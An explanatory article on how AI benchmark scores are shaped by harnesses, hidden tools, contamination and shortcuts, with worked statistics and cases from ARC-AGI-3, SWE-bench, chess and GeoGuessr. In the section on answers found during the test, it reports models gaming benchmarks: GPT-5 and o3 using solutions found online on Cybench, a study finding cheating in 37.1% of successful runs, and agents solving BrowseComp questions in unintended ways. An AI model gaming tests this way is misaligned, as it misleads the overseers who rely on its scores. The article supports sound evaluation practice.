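The Decoder reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, replying to OpenAI, ruled out any harness that was built to solve the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings if every API customer could use them and the company had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when different companies' models run with different settings, but was willing to accept it if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

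An earlier experiment shows why ARC Prize excludes custom-made harnesses. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the 97.1% evidently came from knowledge the builders had put into the harness. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about any game, so any gain from them must have a different cause.

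Using the same harness for every model can still favour some models. If one company trains its model to rely on reasoning from earlier turns and another trains its model to write everything into visible notes, a harness that discards this reasoning will hurt the first model more. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning kept. But letting each company choose its memory system makes it harder to attribute a difference in scores to the models.

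People playing the games remember their reasoning between moves, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning also makes the comparison with people less fair.

The official harness has also changed. By June 2026, ARC Prize had reworded its default prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, according to its announcement *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The new wording may account for some of the difference between an official score from May and one from September.

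### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort.

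| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize opens its results with a summary comparing 62.7% with 99.9%, the best score under each harness. But the 62.7% comes from max effort and the 99.9% from high effort. The scores under the two harnesses were 54.8% and 99.9% at high effort, and 62.7% and 98.6% at max effort.

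OpenAI's stake in the July experiment matters less given these results, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself and found an even larger effect. The higher scores did not come from more computation. At max effort, the standard run cost $26,098 and the Provider Adapter run cost $17,332. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

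Effort made a large difference under the standard harness and almost none under the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% with effort set to "none". These games therefore don't seem to require long reasoning, although someone who saw only the standard scores could reasonably conclude that they do. Long reasoning on each turn may partly make up for what the standard harness discards, but that would not explain why "none" scored twice as high as "low" under that harness. ARC Prize runs each test once, so that result may be noise.

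ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness tests, among other things, whether a model can decide what to write down for later. A model that fails at this may still be able to work out a game's rules. Astra's 99.9% is strong evidence that it can work out the rules, regardless of what its 54.8% shows about its note-taking.

The gap has persisted in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% respectively, so the gap is not limited to OpenAI's models.

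Readers can easily miss that two scores come from different harnesses. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 100.00% for GPT-6.2 in the same ARC-AGI-3 column, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from a provider adapter.

### Crediting one setting at a time

OpenAI changed two settings together, retained reasoning and compaction, so its result cannot show how much each contributed. To find out, a tester needs scores for all four combinations: $y_{00}$ with both settings off, $y_{10}$ with only retained reasoning on, $y_{01}$ with only compaction on, and $y_{11}$ with both on.

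| | Rolling truncation | Compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning discarded | $y_{00}$ = 13.3% | $y_{01}$: no published score |
| Reasoning retained | $y_{10}$: no published score | $y_{11}$ = 38.3% |

The effect of retained reasoning on its own is $y_{10} - y_{00}$, and the effect of compaction on its own is $y_{01} - y_{00}$. The two settings may also help or hinder each other. The interaction measures how far their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

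$$I = (y_{11} - y_{00}) - (y_{10} - y_{00}) - (y_{01} - y_{00}) = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$$

The two published scores show a total gain of 25 points, but not how that gain is divided. Here are four invented pairs of values for the missing cells, all of which fit what OpenAI reported.

| $y_{10}$ | $y_{01}$ | Interaction | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.3% | 13.3% | 0 | Retained reasoning deserves all the credit |
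| 25.8% | 25.8% | 0 | Each setting adds 12.5 points |
| 13.3% | 13.3% | +25 | Neither setting helps without the other |
| 38.3% | 38.3% | −25 | Either setting is enough |

OpenAI describes the changes as if it had made them in sequence. It saw better learning and shorter thinking once the model kept its reasoning, and attributed "the next improvement" to compaction. It gives no score for retained reasoning without compaction. That score would show how much compaction adds when reasoning is already retained, but the score for compaction alone would still be missing. If either setting were enough by itself to produce the full gain, whichever was added first would appear to account for all of it.

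A third change makes the comparison slightly less clean. The official limit was 175,000 characters, while OpenAI's version allowed 175,000 tokens. OpenAI considers these nearly the same, because most of the text is grids, where each character is one token.

Astra's scores give some indication of what the missing cells would show. With effort set to none, a model should produce no private reasoning, so the Provider Adapter should have nothing to retain. Astra's score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If "none" does switch off reasoning, most of the gain at that level must come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. This is only suggestive for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a different and weaker model.

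The Astra scores also give a complete four-cell design for two other factors, harness and effort. Take high and max as the two effort levels. Raising the effort added 7.9 points under the standard harness and removed 1.3 points under the Provider Adapter, so the interaction is

$$98.6 - 99.9 - 62.7 + 54.8 = -9.2$$

Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at high effort, so nothing could have raised that score by more than 0.1 points. A negative interaction might therefore reflect this ceiling effect, rather than effort mattering less once a model has a good memory. Using harder games, on which no condition comes close to 100%, would avoid the problem.

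Noise also affects interactions more than single scores. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of $s$, the difference between two of them has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}s$, and the interaction has a standard error of $2s$. If $s$ is 3 points, an interaction of −9.2 would be only about one and a half standard errors from zero. Testers can reduce the noise by using the same games in all four conditions, calculating the interaction for each game and averaging the results.

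The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and mentioned in a footnote that Astra had run with the two changed settings. TNW, a technology news site, repeated the comparison and later corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Under the standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, a gain of 54.9 of the advertised 92.1 points.

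Crediting the new model with 54.9 points and the harness with the remaining 37.2 is correct only if the model changes first and the harness second. Calculating the split in the other order requires GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the semi-private games with a provider adapter, which neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize gives in its account of the tests. The 38.3% score can't be used because it comes from the public games. If Sol had scored 40% on the semi-private games, the harness would get 32.2 points in that order and the model 59.9.

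### Tools that the tester can switch on and off

ARC Prize's harness code is public, so OpenAI could identify what the harness discarded. Tools are harder to check when they run on a company's own servers. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called Astra's results impressive but complained that outsiders know little about how the system works.

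The tools a model can use by default depend on how people access it. Chat apps such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can usually search the web and run code without any setup, and the model decides when to do so. A developer using the application programming interface (API) normally has to list each tool in the request. A question typed into an app therefore tests a different system from the same question sent through the API. OpenAI warns that its published scores may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the system prompts and available tools are not the same.

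ARC Prize leaves tools off unless its public configuration files declare them. It avoids web search in particular, because a search could expose the semi-private games. The files show what ARC Prize requested, but not whether a company's servers did something more.

Companies sometimes label the scores they report as with or without tools. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, and 92.7% without tools on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find items on a computer screen. The table doesn't include the score in the other condition for either test, so a reader cannot work out how much tools affect the results. Most rows in the table have no tool-use label.

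Memory and tools can add a great deal to a model's score. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, let Anthropic's Opus 5 keep files, search them and run code while it played ARC-AGI-3. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts and scored 99.95% over 25 games, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard.

This comparison has several problems as a measure of what code tools add. Strands Agents is reporting on its own product, and the official score comes from semi-private games. The tools also came with a new form of memory, a log file of every move and board. A model might have gained much of the improvement by searching the log, without running any calculations. Separating the two effects would again take four conditions, with code execution on or off and the log available or not.

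ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code while it played. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

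A success with tools is still evidence about the model. Astra had to work out how the guards move before it could write a program to predict them. But the computer could then use that program to search through possible routes, so the solution does not show that Astra could have planned the route itself.

### Signs of a tool that nobody declared

An outsider who suspects a hidden tool can look for traces of it. None of the usual signs is conclusive.

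| Sign | Why it suggests a tool | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A delay before the answer | A search or a program takes time to run | Hidden reasoning, a busy server or a safety check |
| An unexpected charge or token count | Companies may charge for tool calls, and results add text for the model to read | Hidden reasoning, or a long system prompt |
| Exact arithmetic on long numbers | Language models often slip on long calculations, and calculators do not | Step-by-step calculation in the reasoning tokens |
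| Facts from after the training cutoff | The model could not have learned them in its main training | Later training, a system prompt, stored notes or a good guess |

The absence of these signs is also weak evidence. A calculator can answer in a fraction of a millisecond, and a company that runs one for its own purposes does not have to charge for it. The model may have had a search tool available for every question but used it on only a few.

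An arithmetic test is more informative when the tester varies the length of the numbers. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes $n^2$ single-digit multiplications, which is 100 for ten-digit numbers and 400 for twenty-digit ones. A model that does this in its reasoning tokens should write much more for the longer numbers and make more mistakes. With a calculator, the model only has to copy the numbers correctly, so its token count and accuracy should barely change.

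Suppose a system multiplies twenty-digit numbers correctly every time with its reasoning effort set to none and zero reported reasoning tokens. If that count is accurate, the system probably isn't writing out the multiplication step by step. The most likely explanation is a hidden calculator, though the network might have learned an unusually good internal method. If accuracy instead falls as the numbers grow, the system probably doesn't use a calculator for every question, but it could still call one occasionally.

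Testers can learn what delays and token counts to expect from tool use by running a tool they control. They send the same questions through the same interface with and without code execution declared, in random order and at different times of day. If the undeclared runs show the same delays and equally flat accuracy as the declared ones, that is much stronger evidence of a hidden tool than a single slow answer. This works only if the hidden tool behaves like the public one.

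To check whether a system uses web search, a tester can publish an invented term and its definition on a new web page, then ask the system about the term later. If the system gives that definition, it very probably got it from the page, and the site's records may show a visit. A failure to give the definition doesn't rule out a search, because search engines don't index every new page.

### The rumour about a chess engine

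In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that could play chess about as well as a skilled person. GPT-4, which was better at most tasks, could not finish a game without making illegal moves. Some people suspected that OpenAI had secretly connected gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to a chess engine, a program that calculates good moves.

The tests in *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) bear directly on that rumour, though they were not meant to settle it. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, gave the model the moves of a game so far in standard chess notation and asked it to continue. The model made at least a few thousand moves, none of them illegal. It also played well in positions that had never appeared online, so it could not have been looking up whole games.

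One test used the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model replied by bringing out its own king, one of the worst moves available. An engine built to win would make a normal developing move, but people often answer the Bongcloud with the king, so a predictor of human games would make the same move.

Carlini also tested the model on several thousand chess puzzles. It solved some very hard ones but missed some trivial ones, including one where the right move was to push a pawn. A full-strength chess engine would not miss such a move, but a deliberately weakened one might, so the puzzles are strong evidence only against the model using a strong engine.

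In the most telling test, Carlini used a program to construct legal but absurd sequences of moves that led to the same positions as real games. An engine chooses its move from the current board, and earlier moves matter only in minor ways, such as whether the king has already moved. Any engine, weak or strong, should therefore play equally well after either sequence, but the language model was only about half as good after the absurd ones.

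This makes it very unlikely that an engine was choosing the moves. OpenAI could still have used an engine for normal-looking games and switched it off for strange ones, but there is no evidence for this, and the only reason to suggest it is to defend the rumour.

Carlini offered two explanations for why the absurd histories made the model play worse. The model may have taken the strange moves as a sign of weak players and predicted weak moves, or it may have lost track of the pieces. The test did not distinguish between these explanations. Asking the model where each piece stood might have helped, but a model that completes chess games may not answer questions about them well.

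It was still odd that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess so much better than other models. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes later experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who found that most language models were terrible at chess. Dynomight then got GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by changing the prompt. The two changes that helped most were including three examples of positions with valid moves and having the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next.

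A hidden chess engine would not need examples or repetition. The experiment suggests that the chat format had obscured an ability GPT-4o already had, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct just continued the text it received, which suits a list of moves. This also removes much of the reason to suspect an engine, since gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's success had looked suspicious next to GPT-4's poor play.

Willison points to a December 2023 paper in which OpenAI said that GPT-4's training data included chess games in standard notation, but only games whose players were rated at least 1800, the level of a strong club player. This could explain why no other company's models played well at the time. The statement was about GPT-4, so it is only indirect evidence about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. No outsider could have learned these details of the training data from the moves alone.

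### Guessing where a photo comes from

A question can also contain hidden information. Phones often store a photo's coordinates in the file's metadata, where a system may be able to read them. When OpenAI's o3 became known in 2025 for identifying where users' photos were taken, metadata or web search could each have explained its success instead of visual skill.

Sam Patterson, an expert player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street-level images, played a match against o3 that controlled for image metadata and web search. Patterson planted false coordinates in the image files, which would have led o3 to the wrong places if it had relied on them, but o3 still won. It had searched the web in some rounds, so Patterson repeated those rounds without search and got much the same results.

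Replacing the coordinates in the metadata with false ones is a better control than deleting them. If the score holds after the metadata is deleted, the system evidently did not need it. With false coordinates, a system that relies on the metadata should give a particular wrong answer, so the tester can also see whether the system used the coordinates even in part.

The match was short and involved only one human opponent, so it is weak evidence that o3 is better than expert players in general. It is much better evidence that o3 could locate photos without relying on coordinates or a search. Neither control could show whether o3 had seen images of the same streets during training.

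## Testing whether the answers were already known

If o3's training data included photos of the streets in the GeoGuessr match, o3 may have recognised them without working anything out. This would be contamination, which means exposure to a benchmark's questions, answers or close variants of them, in training or during the test. Critics often suspect contamination when a closed model scores well, and outsiders can't search the training data to check.

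### Four ways to know an answer in advance

The model may have trained on the exact question and its answer, or on a similar question, such as a reworded copy or one built from the same template. It may have trained on published sample tasks, which reveal the benchmark's format and the kinds of problem it contains but not the answers. It may also find the answer online during the test.

A model that has memorised exact items may fail when a single number changes. Students practise the format of an exam before taking it, and few people would call that cheating. But practice on the format matters when a benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles a kind of problem that is new to it.

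Many benchmark questions are easy to find online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A question counted as contaminated if the top five search results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and also the correct answer. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. A page can be online without being in a particular model's training data, so this figure estimates how many questions a model could have seen in training, not how many it did see.

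Exposure to test items does not always raise scores. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models generally did significantly better on exposed items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, but that exposure made little difference on MMLU. Someone who blames a score on contamination therefore has to show both that the model was exposed to the items and that the exposure raised its score.

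| Check | What the tester needs | Routes it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of withheld text | The benchmark's text and ordinary access to the model | Exact items |
| Newly written items | A way to write items as hard as the old ones | Exact items, some close relatives, answers found online |
| Private items | An unpublished set, usually with its owner's help | Exact items, some close relatives, answers found online |
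| Items from before and after the training cutoff | Reliable dates for the items and the training data | Exact items, some close relatives |
| Comparison with reference models | Scores for many models on two benchmarks | Any of the training routes, depending on the second benchmark |

### Completing text that the tester withheld

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python software. A model receives the code and a description of the bug, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to try to get three closed models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to recite parts of these tasks from memory. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to try different prompts. One judge model graded how much task-specific detail the models produced, and another checked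 that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks.

The examples that OpenAI published vary in how strongly they suggest that models had already seen the answers. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and returned the description of the bug, the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the task and its fix. GPT-5.2's prompt already included half of the fix, that a function should not query the database "when username is None". The model added the same check for passwords, as the real fix did, but a good programmer might have guessed that. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a code comment that the fix had deleted. That comment must have been in earlier public versions of the software, so the quotation shows that the model had seen the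 software, which many models train on, but not that it had seen the fix.

Asking a model to recite benchmark text needs only text output, so this check works on closed models. A long, exact completion that the model could not have guessed is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, though it doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the text was absent. The model may have learned the answer without being able to recite it, the company may have trained it not to recite, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. In some attempts, GPT-5 also wrote the opening words of the tested model's reply, which not every interface allows.

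OpenAI also found evidence that exposure had affected the score. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and judged that 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that require a detail missing from the problem description. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2's reasoning text shows that it recalled this parameter from a later version of the software.

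Outsiders usually cannot read a closed model's reasoning, but they can notice when the model passes an item that nobody could solve from the description alone. They can also check items whose published answers are known to be wrong. A model that keeps giving those wrong answers has probably seen the answer key, unless the mistakes are ones that people and models make naturally.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro, where the same probing had found fewer and milder cases. OpenAI later noted that the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Either better models or growing exposure could produce such a rise.

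### New, private and dated items

Writing new items is the most direct check, and it works through any interface. If the model does much worse on the new items than on equally hard old ones, it probably had some advantage on the old ones. However, it is difficult to make sure that the two sets are equally hard. An unchanged score is weak evidence against contamination, because the new items may be easier, or may follow the old templates so closely that a model trained on similar items does well on them too.

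Private items are unpublished, but testing a closed model on them means sending them to the company that runs it. For ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of grid puzzles similar to ConceptARC, the ARC Prize Foundation keeps 120 private tasks for final competition scoring and another 120 semi-private ones. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the semi-private tasks "carry some risk of leakage" because commercial APIs have processed them. If private and public items are equally hard, a much lower score on the private ones suggests that the public ones had leaked. Similar scores do not rule out contamination, because the private items may have leaked too or may closely resemble the public ones. Secrecy also keeps outside critics from checking the items for unintended cues.

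A tester can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a cutoff of May 2025 for data from the public web. The model scored 99.79% on the 2025 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition held in February 2025, and Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated the score. A tester could give the model the 2026 questions and see whether the score falls.

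A lower score on the 2026 questions would suggest that the model had seen the 2025 ones, but the 2026 competition might just have been harder. A similar score would be weak evidence that it had not seen them, because a capable model that had seen them might still do as well on the 2026 set. The May 2025 cutoff is also not definite, because it covers only the web data, and Anthropic also trained the model on material from contractors, users and other companies. A question first published in 2026 may also be a reworking of a much older one.

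### Is a drop of 12 points suspicious?

Suppose a closed model scores 90% on 200 old items and 78% on 200 new ones. The drop and its 95% confidence interval are

$$(0.90 - 0.78) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{200} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{200}} = 0.12 \pm 0.07$$

The true drop is probably between 5 and 19 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Harder new items remain a good one. To check, the tester finds a reference model that cannot have seen the old items, for instance because its training ended before anyone published them. It scores 70% on the old items and 60% on the new ones, also with 200 of each. Its drop of 10 points can't come from contamination, so the new items are probably harder. What matters is how much further the closed model fell:

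$$(0.90 - 0.78) - (0.70 - 0.60) = 0.02 \pm 0.12$$

Noise in four scores widens the margin, as it does for the interaction between two settings. The excess drop could be anywhere from −10 to 14 points, so the test has neither shown contamination nor ruled out that leaked answers added as much as 14 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,100 old and 1,100 new items, or fewer if the tester averages over several reference models.

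Reference models old enough not to have seen the answers are usually weaker than the closed model, and a 12-point fall from 90% may not mean the same as a 10-point fall from 70%. The tester can instead compare the odds of a right answer. The closed model's odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1, a factor of 2.5, while the reference model's fall by a factor of 1.6. The closed model's factor is about 1.6 times as large, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.3, where 1 means no excess. This still doesn't show contamination, but it looks more suspicious than an excess of 2 points. As with predictions, the tester should choose the scale in advance.

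### Using many reference models

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, avoid choosing a scale by hand. Their test uses about twenty reference models of varying ability to learn how scores on one benchmark correspond to scores on another. It treats a model as contaminated if it does better on the original benchmark than its rank on a similar one would predict:

$$\delta = S_D(M) - F_D^{-1}\big(F_{\text{ref}}(S_{\text{ref}}(M))\big)$$

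Here $S_D(M)$ and $S_{\text{ref}}(M)$ are the model's scores on the original benchmark and the similar one. $F_{\text{ref}}$ converts a score on the similar benchmark into a rank among the reference models, and $F_D^{-1}$ finds the score with the same rank on the original. In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the similar benchmark, which corresponds by rank to about 37% on the original. It actually scores 72% on the original, so $\delta$ is 35 points. Both the questions and the reference models are then resampled many times to test whether chance could explain the gap.

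The meaning of a positive result depends on the second benchmark. If that benchmark rewords the original questions, a positive result means the model probably memorised the original wording. If it uses new questions of the same kind, a positive result means the model's advantage is limited to particular questions and perhaps their paraphrases. A different benchmark for the same skill can also show an advantage that depends on the original's format, but ordinary differences between the two benchmarks may produce the same result.

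To validate ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues trained two small models on benchmark questions in many different ways. ConStat detected 89% of the models that should have done worse on reworded questions and 98% of those that should have done worse on new ones. The best rival methods detected 85% and 71%, even though most of the rivals had the unrealistic advantage of calibrating on questions known to be clean. ConStat also flagged several popular open-weight models as contaminated, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B.

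ConStat needs only scores, so a tester can use it on a closed model. But a new closed model often outscores every available reference model, and then the tester has to extrapolate its expected score. If the reference models trained on the same leaked questions, their scores will be inflated too, and the test will be less sensitive. ConStat is designed to pass a model that saw every test question but improved just as much on new ones. Such a model's score would be a good guide to how it does on similar questions, but the test would not show where it learned to answer them.

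### Later training can hide the traces

Many older detection methods look for unusual confidence. The simplest, Loss, averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer, assuming that a model gives higher probabilities to text it has seen. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, and LiRA compares the probabilities with those from a second model. These methods fail when the interface withholds log-probabilities, as most do. Testers can still ask the model to supply text left out of the prompt, measure how similar its repeated answers are, or compare scores.

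Traces of training on benchmark questions can disappear even when testers have full access to the model. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open-weight model to imitate worked solutions to half the questions from six benchmarks, along with clean training problems. Its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a version trained only on the clean problems. They then measured how often each detector gave a higher score to a question the model had seen than to one it had not, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 89% for LiRA and 75% for Loss.

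Wang and Li's group next gave the model a short period of reinforcement learning on clean problems, in which it attempts each problem several times and is trained to favour the attempts that succeed. LiRA fell to 80% and Loss to 61%. With more of this training, Loss and Min-K% fell to about chance. The model's benchmark score stayed high, at 45.6%. The group put the remaining inflation at 7.14 points, but that compares the model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. The gap is 5.0 points when the clean model has the same training.

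The researchers traced the effect to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much any one training step can change the model. With clipping, the model's confidence on unseen questions caught up with its confidence on questions it had seen. When they removed clipping, the Loss test lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy, instead of 14.

Contamination in the final stage of training was even harder to detect. One open-weight reasoning model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1% after it trained on benchmark questions with worked reasoning, yet most detectors did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had never seen, so the leaked ones did not stand out. The easiest method for outsiders, asking the model to complete withheld text, scored between 50% and 57% on the four models tested. The researchers contaminated these small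 models on purpose, so the results are not evidence of what any company has done. They do mean that finding no traces of contamination is very weak evidence that a reasoning model is free of it.

A model can also be exposed to a benchmark during reinforcement learning. According to *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), the first systematic study of this, the usual detection methods suit earlier stages, in which training raises the probability of particular text. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer however the model reaches it, so there may be no particular text for these methods to detect. Wang and Li's group found no significant score inflation from such exposure, but they tested only short training runs.

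### What Gemini's reasoning gave away about ARC

Models receive ARC-AGI puzzles, like the text version of ConceptARC, as digits instead of colours. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention ARC or any colours, but the model's reasoning included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's own display uses those colours for 3 and 6. A model that knew ARC's ten colours but not which digit stood for which would have a 1 in 90 chance of matching both correctly by guessing.

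Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model's training, and call the result "knowledge overfitting". The only such passage they print is good evidence that Gemini recognised the format, but it doesn't show that any of the test puzzles were in its training data. The fact that 3 means green probably doesn't help much with solving a puzzle, but Gemini's use of it is a sign of exposure to ARC material. The model may have learned something more useful from that material, such as which kinds of rule ARC's designers tend to use.

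Private test items stop a model from memorising the answers, but a model can still prepare for ARC's private puzzles by practising on the public ones, which have the same format and draw on similar ideas. Chollet and colleagues believe this is now happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they cannot tell whether companies intend it or how much it raises scores.

It can be hard to say whether a model was trained for a benchmark. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports that the model was trained on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles but not specifically for ARC-AGI-2, on which it scored 69.17%. However, ARC-AGI-2's public training puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, so the model had already practised on them. ARC Prize publishes these puzzles for people and models to learn from, and Anthropic broke no rule by using them. But the score no longer measures how the model copes with an unfamiliar kind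 of puzzle. A tester could estimate the effect of practice by replacing the digits in the puzzles with unfamiliar symbols, or by using counterfactual tasks, which alter a rule so that the familiar answer is wrong.

### Answers found during the test

A system with web access can find a benchmark's answers online even if they weren't in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied systems that search the web and read pages over many steps before they answer. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks and recorded every page it opened. Another model then judged whether a page gave away the answer.

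| Benchmark | Questions | Agent opened a page with the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 3 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 0.9% |

The share also depends on the agent. Google's closed Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, compared with 2.7% for Tongyi.

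Estimating the effect on the score is harder. On MedMCQA, Tongyi got about 97.5% right after finding a page with the answer, and 84.4% when its searches found only links to sites that host benchmarks or exam questions. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, the leaked answers added about 3 points (24.3% of the 13.1-point difference). This is in line with the maximum of 4% that Wang and Zhang's group report across the benchmarks. Web access raised the MedMCQA score by 14.9 points, so most of the gain probably came from ordinary research.

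The assumption of equal difficulty is doubtful, though. On MedQA, the agent did worse on questions where links to such sites appeared (88.0%) than on the rest (92.8%), perhaps because it searched longer on hard questions.

A better way to measure a leak's effect is to block the leaked pages and ask the questions again. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which tests whether a system can find obscure facts online. An improved detector had flagged 11 questions that a team of Opus 4.6 agents had solved in an unintended way. With the leaked pages blocked, the agents still solved 8 of the 11, so a system that opens a page with the answer may not have needed it. The overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

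CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, found the same behaviour on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges. It identified three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge using a solution from the internet, one for o3, and none for the other models it tested. According to NIST, at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs show successful cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found some form of cheating in 37.1% of successful runs across 22 models, so a low rate in one audit does not mean the rate will be low in another.

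Testers who supply their own search tool can log every page and block sites that host benchmark answers. NIST reports that models performed worse when Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, blocked the dataset site Hugging Face. If the search runs inside a company's product, outsiders usually see only the links the product displays, and the system may have read the answer on a page it didn't list.

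## Changing the task to detect shortcuts and test for general rules

A system can do well on questions it has never seen by using a shortcut, a cue that gives correct answers without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Testers can look for shortcuts by deleting something the solver should need, altering a rule so that the familiar answer is wrong, or enlarging the problem until the system fails. These tests need only ordinary access to the model, so they suit closed models. However, a changed task may be harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured.

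### Removing part of the input

A partial-input test deletes the question, the image or a key premise and checks whether the score stays high. Suppose a puzzle reads, "Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Carl. Who is tallest, Anna, Ben or Carl?" Without the first statement, the answer could be Anna or Ben. A system that still answers "Anna" is probably relying on the order of the names or on a similar puzzle in its training data.

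*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) applied the test to GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual reasoning tasks. Astra scored 53.6% with the images or video and 6.6% without them, under the same prompt and grading. In three attempts without the images or video, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. The paper attributes most of these passes to lucky guesses between two possible answers, such as whether or not a seated musician could reach the conductor. So very little of the 53.6% could have come from the text alone.

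Multiple-choice tests leave more room for shortcuts. On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark of questions with images, closed models averaged 51.47% without the image, 21.27 points less than with it. The text and answer options alone therefore put them about 26 points above the 25.92% expected from random guessing. The paper found that models answered without the image mainly by eliminating options, using knowledge of the subject and guessing.

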